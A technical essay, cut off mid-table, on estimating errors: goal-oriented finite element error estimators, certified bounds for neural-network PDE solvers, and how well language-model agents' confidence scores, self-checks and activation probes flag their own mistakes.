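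For nonlinear problems, the full estimator has two extra terms that programs often leave out: a remainder from treating the problem as locally linear, and the error from stopping the equation solver early. Endtmayer, Langer and colleagues (2024) show in *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* that if these terms together are at most a fraction α of the rest of the estimate, the limits widen to (1 − b)/(1 + α) and (1 + b)/(1 − α). With b = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the index can lie anywhere from 0.42 to 1.88.

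The linear treatment can also go badly wrong. Suppose an engineer wants J, the squared distance between u(1/8) and a design value of 6/128. The computed value of u(1/8) equals the design value, so the computed J and its slope are both zero. A program that takes the slope at the computed solution therefore gets zero weights and an error estimate of zero, although the true J is (1/128)². *A Note on the Reliability of Goal-Oriented Error Estimates* concerns this kind of error, which arises when a program discards the higher-order terms.

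### Errors that cancel

Contributions to the error in J can be positive or negative, so they can cancel, and reducing only one of them can make the result worse. Suppose the user wants the difference u(1/8) − u(3/8). Both computed heights are too low by 1/128, so the computed difference is exact. The first element contributes 1/128 to the error and the second contributes −1/128. If someone splits only the first element in half, u(1/8) becomes exact, u(3/8) stays wrong, and the difference is off by 1/128.

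When the computed error is zero, the saturation assumption holds only if the richer solution's error is also zero. It holds here for quadratic elements, because the exact u is a parabola, but fails for the mesh with only its first element halved. According to Endtmayer, Langer and Wick, nobody can prove the assumption for every quantity of interest because the computed error may be zero. Proofs exist for particular equations and quantities, but Endtmayer and colleagues know of no general technique for checking it. Endtmayer, Langer and Wick (2020) point out in *Reliability and efficiency of DWR-type a posteriori error estimates* that, with the curve-fitting shortcut, the assumption fails for any wrong displacement at a node. The fitted curve passes through the computed value there, so it gives the same wrong answer.

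Error contributions from different elements can cancel, so a program has reason to total them both with and without their signs. The signed sum estimates the error in J and determines when to stop. The program ignores the signs when choosing which elements to refine, since a large contribution matters even if another currently offsets it. The *indicator index* is the sum of the unsigned contributions divided by the true error. A value far above 1 is a sign of heavy cancellation.

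A more cautious option is to multiply the energy error of u_h by the energy error of the approximate adjoint, which gives up the benefit of cancellation. The product is a guaranteed upper bound if each factor is. On the string with J(u) = u(1/8), the product is 0.0722 × 0.25 = 0.018, or 2.3 times the true error. *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) proves a computable bound of this form. The bound takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary energy estimate and doesn't give the sign of the error. It can also be much larger than the true error when the errors in u_h and in the adjoint lie in different parts of the domain.

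When users want several numbers at once, the errors in those numbers can also cancel each other. If the errors in three quantities are 1, 1 and −2, their sum has an error of zero, and a program designed to reduce the error in the sum would stop even though all three are wrong. To prevent this, Endtmayer and colleagues describe adding the sizes of the errors, often after dividing each by the size of its quantity so that large quantities don't dominate. The program then needs the sign of each error, which it has to estimate from the richer solution. A wrong sign would bring back some of the cancellation.

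### When even a better adjoint misses the error

Nochetto, Veeser and Verani (2007) give a simple case in *A safeguarded dual weighted residual method* where a higher-order adjoint is not good enough. Their region is L-shaped with an even load, and the quantity of interest is approximately the slope of the solution at one point. They asked for an error of at most 0.1 and started from a mesh of 12 triangles, with quadratic elements for the adjoint. The estimate was 0.071, so the program stopped at once. The true error was 1.66, giving an effectivity index of about 0.04.

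The quantity depended on such a small part of the region that quadratic elements on the coarse mesh barely captured it. The term the method discards held most of the information about J. In theory a sufficiently fine starting mesh prevents this, but how fine it must be depends on the problem and is hard to check in practice. An adaptive program also makes its most important choices in the early, coarse stages.

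Their remedy adds a second term, E₂, to the usual estimate E₁. E₂ bounds the part of the error that comes from replacing the true adjoint with an approximation:

error in J ≤ E₁ + E₂

On the same 12 triangles, E₂ was 93.5, far too large for the program to stop. After eight rounds of refinement, the mesh had 7,561 unknowns, E₁ was 0.073 and E₂ was only 0.0009. The true error was 0.0088, so the final bound was more than eight times the true error, but the user could rely on it to decide when to stop. Because E₂ shrinks faster than E₁, the safeguard makes almost no difference once the mesh is fine.

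The safeguard needs information that a general-purpose program may not have. The proof covers one model equation with a smooth load and uses known results about how its solutions behave near corners. E₂ also contains a constant, and in the experiment Nochetto and colleagues set the whole factor in front of the residuals to 1. The theorem guarantees the bound for a large enough constant, so the guarantee does not extend to that choice. They call their contribution modest in scope, which seems fair, but they showed that the error in the weights needs its own estimate.

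### What would supply the weights for an agent?

An AI agent's task can be treated similarly. Each step corresponds to an element, the quantity of interest is whether the finished work is right, and a step's weight is the effect a fault there would have on the result. Suppose an agent takes four steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a fault, and only the first step affects the number the user asked for. The chance of at least one fault is 34%, but the chance that the number is wrong is 10%. A reviewer with time to check only one step should check the first.

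For the string, one extra equation gives the weights of all the elements together. An agent's run has no such equation. Someone could instead rerun the task from step t, with that step right in some runs and faulty in others, and take

weight of step t = P(success if the step is right) − P(success if it is faulty)

With 50 steps and 20 reruns of each version, this requires 2,000 partial runs, and each weight would still have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Each weight would also apply only to the particular fault that the experimenter put in. The weights may not add up either, because an agent may notice an early fault and repair it, or two faults that are harmless separately may ruin the result together.

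The simplest practical method uses no weights and multiplies together the agent's confidence in each step. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this assumes the steps are independent and that small calibration errors accumulate. If the agent's confidence is 0.99 at each of 50 steps, the product is 0.61. If the right figure for each step was 0.98, the product should have been 0.36, so an error of one percentage point per step becomes an error of 24 points for the task. Dependence between steps can instead make the product too low. If all 50 steps rest on one assumption with a 99% chance of being true, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance of success is 0.99 rather than 0.61.

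Multiplying the steps' chances of success also gives every step full weight, because it treats any failed step as a failure of the whole task. In the four-step example, it would give a 66% chance of success, but the chance of getting the wanted number right is 90%.

### Step confidence or task length?

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested the confidence, from 0 to 1, that AI agents had to state at every step of a task. The agents shopped in a simulated store (WebShop), did household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and used copies of 11 real websites (REAL). Matsnev compared three prompting methods on five models, with 100 tasks per method on each of these sets. The most detailed results are for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025.

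On these tasks and on two variants with vague instructions, GPT-5.1's stated confidence at the last step was higher than its success rate under every method. The average gap between the two (the expected calibration error) ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

Multiplying the confidences within each run seemed to separate successes from failures well, at least on ALFWorld. Matsnev then replaced the confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1, and in a separate test scored each run as 1 divided by its number of steps. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the three prompting methods.

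| Tasks | Real confidences, multiplied | Random numbers, multiplied | Task length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| WebShop | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| REAL | 0.46 to 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.54 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

On ALFWorld, length alone did better than the real confidences under all three methods. Failed runs there are longer than successful ones, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product, whatever the numbers mean. On WebShop, the real confidences beat length by 0.02 to 0.05, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks. On REAL, length didn't help and the confidences were mostly close to useless, although one method reached 0.66.

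The paper's reported results appear to come from a plain product, although its formula takes the geometric mean, which would remove most of the effect of length. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 57.5% of tasks with the simplest method, and the random scores had a calibration error of 0.565. Scores close to zero would produce a calibration error close to the success rate.

The confidences do carry some information, however. With the simplest prompting method, the confidence at the last step alone had an AUROC of 0.86 on WebShop, compared with 0.74 for length. Any method that combines step confidences should outperform a count of the steps before anyone credits it with detecting uncertainty.

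### Which steps carry the information?

An agent's uncertainty at its last step seems to be unusually informative about whether it has failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked several uncertainty measures through long research tasks, using five models and three benchmarks. In runs of at least 11 steps, all the measures predicted failure weakly until the agent was 80% to 90% of the way through, then improved sharply at completion. One explanation in the paper is that an agent may be very unsure during a search that it later abandons, and that doubt has little to do with the final answer. The abandoned steps then have a weight near zero. Unfortunately, the signal arrives after the agent has spent most of the time and money, and perhaps acted on a mistake.

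Several groups are trying to approximate this weighting. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that token probabilities and stated confidence were not enough to identify failures in long tasks, and that failures were associated with dependencies among steps. It proposes passing uncertainty along a graph of those dependencies instead of a simple sequence. *UProp* (2025) samples many runs and uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. SAUP weights each step according to the situation. According to Matsnev, it improved AUROC by up to 20% over using the last step alone.

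These weights are statistical associations, which are a weaker basis than an adjoint. If two steps go wrong together because both rely on the same bad file, repairing one would not repair the other. A method that learns from sampled runs can also miss a fault that all the samples share, much as the quadratic elements barely captured Nochetto's quantity of interest. The weights also have no counterpart to E₂, a term that would bound the error from using the wrong weights.

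Finished runs offer somewhat better evidence. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) trains a monitor using the first critical error that the agent never corrected. Steps before that error count as valid, and later steps count as already heading for failure. This excludes mistakes that the agent repaired, which an unweighted count would include. But somebody has to identify that error in each training run, and the monitor must then recognize similar errors in unfinished runs.

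Weighting errors by their effect on the result requires knowing what result the user wants. In the dual weighted residual method, the user specifies that result as J. An agent has to infer it from the request, so it can carry out every step correctly and still buy the wrong colour of shirt. Matsnev therefore asked agents to separately score how incomplete the request was, and told them to ask the user whenever the score reached 0.5. Half of the tasks in this test had details removed. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked in 48% of the incomplete cases, and 94% of its questions concerned incomplete requests. On the shopping tasks, it asked in about 10% of the incomplete cases, and most of its questions concerned requests that were already complete.

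## What happens when the solver or the error estimator is a neural network?

Researchers can rarely compute the true error in an agent's work, so it is hard to tell whether its flags are accurate. For differential equations, they can often test error estimates directly against a reference solution accurate enough to stand in for the truth. Some neural networks in this field produce the approximate solution, which researchers can still assess using classical theory. Others help produce the error estimate itself, and most of the classical guarantees no longer apply to those estimates.

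### Training a network to satisfy an equation

A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) takes a position x and returns a height v(x). The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, so a computer can work out its derivatives and put v into the equation. For the string under an even load, training adjusts those numbers to make the following loss small:

loss = average of (1 + v″(x))² over sampled points + α (v(0)² + v(1)²)

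The first part of the loss is the squared residual. The second penalises a string that is not fixed at its ends, with a weight α that the user chooses. Training needs no examples of correct solutions. Because the loss measures how badly v fails to satisfy the equation, it can look like an error estimate.

Some versions use the integrated equation from the finite element method and check it against a finite set of test functions. Suppose these are the three tent-shaped functions with peaks at x = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Each check then depends only on the values of v at the nodes, so x(1 − x)/2 + sin(4πx) passes all three. Its loss is zero, but its energy error is about 8.9.

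Führer and Rojas (2026), in *A Posteriori Analysis of Neural Network Approximations of Partial Differential Equations*, explain how this affects training. The loss can go to zero while the error stops falling, because a loss of this kind bounds the error only from below. If η is the square root of the loss, they prove that every candidate function satisfies

C₁ η ≤ error ≤ C₂ (η + ρ)

provided that the equation has one solution and responds stably to small changes. The extra term ρ collects the part of the residual that the test functions miss, weighted by element size. In the string example, (h/π)‖r‖ is also 8.9, so the missed part accounts for the whole error.

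Their first test was a problem on a square with a known solution, which a network with 1,761 adjustable parameters had to find. They tried three losses that included both η and ρ. With each, the square root of the loss stayed around twice the true error, an effectivity index of about 2. The ratio varied more with the classical PINN loss. When they trained on η alone, the ratio seemed to shrink during training, and the error was clearly larger after the same number of steps.

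### A bound that training cannot fool, and how sampling breaks it

If an upper bound holds for every candidate, it does not matter how anyone found the candidate. For the string, any v that is zero at both ends satisfies

‖e′‖ ≤ (1/π) ‖r‖

The factor h from the earlier bound is missing here because a network generally gets the heights at the nodes wrong. If training brings the right-hand side down to 0.01, the energy error is at most 0.01, even if the training used this bound as its loss.

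That argument depends on the residual over the whole domain, but a PINN usually checks it only at sampled points. Suppose the points are the nine multiples of 1/8 from 0 to 1, and the network returns x(1 − x)/2 + sin(8πx). The residual is −64π² sin(8πx), which is zero at all nine points, so the loss is zero. The energy error is 17.8. The bound computed from the full residual is 142, which is valid but eight times the actual error.

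Simpson's rule failed in the same way on the sine load, but that failure required an unlucky choice of load. Training makes such a failure more likely because it searches for functions whose residual is small at the sampled points and doesn't penalize the residual anywhere else.

Führer and Rojas saw the effect in practice, with ρ included in the loss. Their initial mesh of four triangles gave 24 sample points inside the square and 16 on its boundary. After a few steps the error stopped falling, and the loss was well below it. They then had the program recompute the loss with more points per triangle and split the triangles where the two results disagreed most. By step 4,000 it was using 2,322 interior points, the error was still falling, and the ratio of loss to error was around 1.4. This repair is practical, but it does not restore the proof, because both sampling rules can miss the same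 feature.

### Bounding the residual between the points

A guarantee requires some limit on what the network can do between the points, and the network's formula can supply one. If a unit in the network computes tanh(2x − 1) and x lies between 0 and 0.5, its output must lie between −0.77 and 0. *Interval arithmetic* carries such limits through every layer and through the derivatives, so a program can bound the residual over a whole box of positions.

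Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, use this to compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on the size of a network or its residual. Their program uses Dörfler marking, as in mesh refinement, to choose and split the boxes that contribute most to the gap between the limits. They prove that the gap can shrink by a fixed factor each round. They also explain that sampling alone is not enough because a network can have a very narrow spike that all the samples miss.

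A bound on the residual still has to be converted into a bound on the error. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) bounds the residual and then the error for PINNs that solved the heat and wave equations. The table gives the program's estimate of the residual, the guaranteed bound on the residual, and the bound on the error, which also accounts for errors in the initial conditions. The error bounds for the two equations use different norms, so they can't be compared with each other.

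| Equation | Estimated residual | Guaranteed limit on residual | Guaranteed limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, one dimension | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0051 |
| Heat, three dimensions | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 0.0056 |
| Wave, one dimension | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.0279 |
| Wave, three dimensions | 0.0030 | 0.0107 | 0.0399 |

In one dimension, the guaranteed limit is barely larger than the estimate. In the worst case, the wave equation in three dimensions, it is 3.6 times the estimate, even though the program used a billion boxes. Haugen and colleagues report limits instead of effectivity indices, so it is unclear how far the values in the last column exceed the true errors.

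Their procedure accepts the network once the error bound falls below the user's tolerance, and otherwise halves the boxes and tries again. It may run forever on a network that is accurate enough, because the bound can overestimate the error, but it never accepts one that isn't. They argue that such checks have to come after training, because in general no algorithm can guarantee in advance that training will find a good network. *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (2026) adds that a bound is useless if no network can make it small, and proves for its own problem that networks with an arbitrarily small bound exist, though finding one is a separate problem.

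Similar work covers *neural operators*, networks that take a whole function, such as a load, and return the whole solution, so a single operator can handle many loads without retraining. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) shows that sampling can hide a change in the input as well. In its example, two inputs agree at all eight grid points, yet the exact outputs differ by 0.1 everywhere. The paper's method bounds the output and the residual between the grid points, then converts the residual bound into an error bound using a constant for the equation. For a string of length 1 with fixed ends, the constant is 1/8, so a residual of at most 0.08 everywhere means no point is more than 0.01 out of place. Near a resonance, the constant can be so large that a small residual doesn't guarantee a small error.

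They also used the method to bound the highest temperature that a weather model with 572.5 million parameters predicts in a region, but this does not bound the forecast's error.

### The error in one number

The dual weighted residual method also works on a network's solution. Minakowski and Richter (2021), in *A priori and a posteriori error estimates for the Deep Ritz method*, used it on networks trained to minimise an energy instead of a residual. Such a loss is hard to interpret as an error because the user does not know the minimum energy. Minakowski and Richter solved the adjoint problem with finite elements on a coarse mesh. For a finite element solution, solving the adjoint on the same mesh gives an error estimate of zero. A network's solution does not satisfy the finite element equations, so even a crude adjoint provides some information about its error.

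One test estimated the error in the solution's value at a single point of an L-shaped region. With 5 or 16 unknowns in the adjoint problem, the estimate was between 0.47 and 1.97 times the true error. With 640 unknowns, it was between 0.99 and 1.05 times the true error. The reference value has a stated uncertainty of 0.002, and some of the errors were below 0.005, so the close agreement is less certain than it looks. In a second test, on slowly flowing liquid, the ratio of estimated to true error was between 0.90 and 1.23.

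Minakowski and Richter state that this is not a guaranteed bound, and the string example shows why. If J(u) = u(1/8) and the adjoint is solved with four elements, the estimate for a candidate v that is zero at both ends equals half the error in its height at x = 1/4. The function x(1 − x)/2 + sin(4πx) has the right height there, so its estimate is zero, but its height at 1/8 is wrong by 1. The estimator may work well on networks produced by ordinary training and still fail badly on a network trained to make the estimate small.

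### When a network supplies the estimate

In *Neural network guided adjoint computations in dual weighted residual error estimation*, Roth, Schröder and Wick (2021) reversed the roles, solving the original equation with finite elements and the adjoint with a small network. They compared the result with an adjoint computed by finite elements on six successively refined meshes. The table gives the ranges of the effectivity index.

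| Equation and quantity of interest | Finite element adjoint | Network adjoint |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equation, average | 0.98 to 1.07 | 0.97 to 1.07 |
| Linear equation, average over one corner | 0.99 to 1.17 | 0.95 to 1.12 |
| Linear equation, average of the square | 0.78 to 1.37 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| Nonlinear equation, average of the square | 0.71 to 1.72 | 0.45 to 1.36 |

The network did as well as finite elements on the first two problems. On the third it underestimated the error on every mesh, and on the coarsest mesh the true error was nearly four times the estimate. Roth and colleagues consider the indices close enough to 1 and the refined meshes reasonable. That is fair for choosing which elements to refine, but an estimator that is always too low is unreliable for deciding when to stop refining.

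A *learned error model* learns from examples rather than from the adjoint equation used to train the previous network. Someone runs a quick solver and an accurate one on the same problems, then trains a model to predict how their results differ, using features that take little computation, such as the size of the residual. On new problems, the model predicts the error without running the accurate solver. The prediction can be much closer to the true error than a guaranteed bound, because the model learns what errors are typical and doesn't have to allow for the worst case.

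A neural network used this way is less reliable when new problems differ from those it was trained on. Knowing how the solver works can help predict its error on them. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, split a neural operator's error into two parts: how well the operator approximates the solution at each frequency, and how much of each frequency the new input contains. In four controlled experiments, the combined measure predicted the error on both familiar and shifted inputs, while overall error figures could mislead. *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* (2025) bounds an operator's error on harder inputs by the sum of its error on the training inputs, its error at the boundary, and a measure of its inconsistency with itself. Without the first two terms, self-consistency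 would prove nothing about accuracy.

Another option is to let the network make the prediction and use the equation to estimate its error. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) takes one step of Newton's method from the network's output and uses the size of the step as the estimate. For x² = 2 and an output of 1.4, the step is 0.04/2.8 = 0.0143, almost exactly the true error. The estimate can be far off when the prediction is poor. For an output of 0.01, the step is about 100, but the true error is 1.4. The paper's theorem therefore covers only predictions that meet a certain condition. The theorem's constants come from the equation and are fixed without looking at the trained network.

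### Inside and outside the training range

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) compares a guaranteed bound with a statistical one on the same predictions. The test case is a heart treatment in which an electrode sends electric pulses through tissue, and the quantity of interest is the impedance between the electrode and ground. One network took the ratio of blood conductivity to tissue conductivity as input and was trained on 17 accurate solutions with ratios between 1.7 and 3.75. A second network also took the electrode's length as input and was trained on 64 solutions.

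Each network predicted a voltage field and a current field. The program builds the boundary values and the conservation of charge into these fields, so even a bad prediction satisfies them exactly. Comparing the two fields gives a guaranteed interval for the impedance, much as comparing q with the approximate slope did for the string. The statistical method, *conformal prediction*, measured the network's errors on 20 or 24 held-out cases from the training range and set an interval wide enough to cover about 90% of similar cases.

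| Network and test range | Guaranteed interval contains the true value | Width of guaranteed interval | 90% conformal interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, inside | 6 of 6 | at most 0.002% | 5 of 6 |
| One input, outside | 6 of 6 | 0.8% to 15% | 0 of 6 |
| Two inputs, inside | 12 of 12 | at most 0.002% | 12 of 12 |
| Two inputs, outside | 8 of 8 | 0.3% to 25% | 0 of 8 |

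Inside the training range, the two methods gave intervals of comparable width. Outside it, the conformal intervals missed all 14 true values, and the errors were at least nine times what the intervals allowed. This is consistent with the theory of conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage only on average and only for cases from the same source as the held-out ones. But the conformal interval looks the same inside and outside the training range, so it doesn't warn the user, whereas the guaranteed interval does by widening when the fields no longer fit together.

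The first network also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number. That number was off by 0.02% to 0.9% inside the range and by 19% to 140% outside it.

However, a guaranteed interval can be too wide to use. Dovelos also trained a neural operator whose voltages were typically accurate to within 0.4 millivolts on a scale of 1 volt, but its guaranteed intervals were more than 1,000 times as wide as the impedance. The grid had cells only a nanometre thick, and an error of 0.1 millivolts across such a cell creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre. After Dovelos changed the mesh, trained in the energy norm and used a larger network, the widths fell to between 0.57% and 0.84% of the impedance in all 12 tests inside the range. Outside the range, they were between 9% and 42 times the impedance.

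The time saved was also small. Predicting and checking took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for solving the problem with finite elements and checking the solution. The finite element interval was at least 200,000 times narrower. Dovelos expects worthwhile savings only on larger problems, where solving takes much longer than checking.

### Choosing outputs by their estimated error

A learned error estimate becomes riskier when someone uses it to choose among outputs. Suppose every approximate string in the training data is wrong by some multiple of sin(8πx). The energy error is then ‖r‖/(8π), so a model trained on these data learns to divide the residual by 8π. Its effectivity index is 1 on every training case, while the guaranteed bound, ‖r‖/π, is eight times the true error. Now suppose someone generates two new candidates, one with this rippled error and one with a smooth error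 shaped like sin(πx).

| Candidate | True error | Learned estimate | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rippled error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Smooth error | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |

Choosing the lowest learned estimate selects the smooth candidate, whose error is four times the other candidate's and eight times its own estimate. The bound also ranks the smooth candidate first, so a bound does not always pick the better output. But the smooth candidate's error does fall within its bound of 2. A user who needs an error below 0.5 would accept the smooth candidate based on the learned estimate and reject it based on the bound.

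With more candidates, the search has more chances to find one that the model underestimates. A design program that varied the length of Dovelos's electrode could leave the training range in the same way, and the conformal interval would be no wider. Dovelos did not run such a search, so how often this would happen is unknown.

A language model's confidence score is also a learned estimate, with no bound that covers every possible answer. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, and each of its wrong answers has an independent 2% chance of getting a confidence score above 0.99. If the system generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a wrong answer scored above 0.99 is 87%. Training a model to improve its own flags can apply the same kind of selection over far more outputs.

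## What do a language model's signals about its own errors track?

A language model's confidence score can only reflect something that usually goes with being right, such as how strongly the model favours one answer or whether it accepts that answer when asked to check it. The calculation doesn't refer to the truth, so the score can miss a confident error, where the model favours and accepts a wrong answer.

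### Calculating each signal

*Answer probability* is the product of the token probabilities in the answer. When a task permits only a few answers, Xie and colleagues divide this product by the total for all the permitted answers:

confidence = P(chosen answer) / Σ P(permitted answer)

Suppose a model has to label a news story and gives "Sports" a probability of 0.3, "Business" 0.1 and the other labels almost nothing. The remaining 0.6 goes to words that are not labels. Dividing the probability of "Sports" by the total for all the labels gives an adjusted confidence of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. This adjustment raised the AUROC of one small model by 0.33 on yes-or-no questions but made almost no difference to some of the others.

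A second approach is to ask the model about an answer it has already given. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used the probability that a model assigns to its answer being true, which they called P(True). The Yes-or-No score described earlier is a later version of P(True). The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

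*Stated confidence* is a number in the model's reply. The model generates it token by token like any other text, so it does not have to match any of the probabilities above.

*Self-consistency* comes from asking the same question several times and taking the share of replies that give the most common answer. Different wordings of one answer would count as disagreement, so *semantic entropy* first groups the replies by meaning and then computes

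H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of replies in each group. Suppose ten replies about the capital of Australia consist of "Canberra" six times, "It is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" twice. After grouping, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50 using natural logarithms. Without grouping it would be 0.95. If all ten replies were "Sydney", the entropy would be zero and the self-consistency 100%, the most confident result possible.

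A *probe* uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Researchers train the weights on answers already marked right or wrong. Outside users rarely have access to activations, and some commercial services don't supply token probabilities either, so their users can rely only on stated confidence and repeated sampling.

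### Ranking ordinary errors

These signals work fairly well on ordinary benchmark questions. Xie and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on seven sets of questions, using answer probability for classification and the Yes-or-No score for mathematics and trivia. Average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 across the models, and average calibration error ranged from 0.11 to 0.26.

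They then gave Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models they tested, three kinds of extra training on the same seven tasks. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches a model to reproduce example answers. *Reinforcement learning* rewards it for good outputs, and *direct preference optimization* trains it to favour the better of two answers.

| Extra training for Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
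|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Their explanation is that these methods reward different things. Suppose that, among questions a model cannot tell apart, one answer is right 60% of the time. A model trained to predict the examples does best by giving that answer a probability of 0.6. A model rewarded for each right answer does best by choosing that answer every time, so the probability it gives the answer moves towards 1.

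The table supports only part of this. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning before its release, and another round left its AUROC almost unchanged and slightly lowered its calibration error. The experiment therefore shows that further reinforcement learning did not repair the scores, but it does not show that reinforcement learning had damaged them. Supervised fine-tuning did repair them, but only for tasks that were also in its training data.

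Fine-tuning made the confidence scores easier to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. The original scores would also make it hard to choose a threshold that fits a review budget.

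Reinforcement learning can also improve self-assessment when the reward is for the assessment itself. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two choices. On mathematics, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for self-consistency with five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The gain is small, but the trained model does not have to solve the problem first. It scored only 0.64 on science questions.

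This training also left the models' problem-solving ability intact. Supervised training on bare labels ("solve" or "delegate") reduced models' performance in mathematics to about a third of its original level, on average. Xie and colleagues had avoided most of this damage by using the model's own correct solutions as training examples.

Models can also act on confidence without special training. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. Eight of eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, gained accuracy by delegating on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. Across several sets of questions, the correlation between choosing to answer and having been right in an earlier test was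 at most 0.32. Some of this correlation may come from visible clues such as the length of the question, so it is modest evidence that models have access to an internal confidence signal.

### Tests on models from 2026

Open mathematical problems make a good test because the model cannot have memorized the answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model then tried to settle the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. The selection excluded every problem the model thought it would probably fail to solve, so the model might have done better at ranking a more mixed set.

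Stated confidence was much less useful in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested agents that answer questions from evidence. In the condition with buried evidence, GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 answers a confidence of 90% or more. These answers had an average confidence of 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right. Five answers had lower confidence, and four of those were wrong. Reviewing only the answers below 90% would therefore catch four errors and miss 22. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across confidence levels.

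Models can even be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a young author's writing. Several treated simple language as a sign of youth, although adults can also write simply. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. A reviewer who checked the least confident answers from Gemini, GPT-4o or Grok would have been checking the ones more likely to be right. This is one narrow task, and a sentence about the intended audience helped GPT-5.6 Sol considerably but did almost nothing for the three weakest models.

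Better behaviour can also make a model's remaining errors harder to flag. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that as models learn to say when they do not know, most of their remaining errors are confident ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 70 with low confidence and 30 with high confidence. If it learns to decline 60 of the questions it got wrong with low confidence, 40 errors remain, 30 of them confident. A flag that catches only the low-confidence errors would then catch 25% of the total instead of 70%.

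### A confidence signal just after the answer

Models sometimes reject their own first choice of answer, which they could never do if they judged it only by reusing the probability behind it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these rejections in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence and then judged whether each answer was correct. It answered 75.5% correctly and, when checking, accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

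In a batch of 1,000 such answers, about 245 would be wrong. The model would reject 78 of these, along with 15 right answers. A reviewer who read only the rejected answers would find that about five in six were wrong, but would miss the other 167 errors among the 907 accepted answers. The accepted answers would have an error rate of 18%, not far below the 24.5% for the whole batch.

Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations at the line break immediately after the answer, before the model had processed the instruction to check it. The probe predicted whether the model would later accept the answer with an AUROC of 0.986. On wrong answers alone, its AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for a combination of stated confidence and token probability.

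Those high figures are for predicting the model's verdict, including mistaken ones. For predicting whether the answer was actually right, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and token probability 0.76. A perfect probe of the verdict would still miss the 68% of wrong answers that Gemma accepts.

To test whether the signal affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's representation of each answer with an average. The model then lost almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the activations at the line break in a middle layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only the signal at the line break made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

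The signal contains information that token probabilities lack. Among wrong answers, token probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject. Asking Gemma for a second answer raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the probe weakly predicted whether the replacement would be right (AUROC 0.61), while stated confidence was close to chance. The main results held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and for a different task.

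### Correctness or self-judgement?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers may learn to predict the model's own judgment of each answer instead of whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so the difference is easy to miss.

| Answer | Model judges it right | Model judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|
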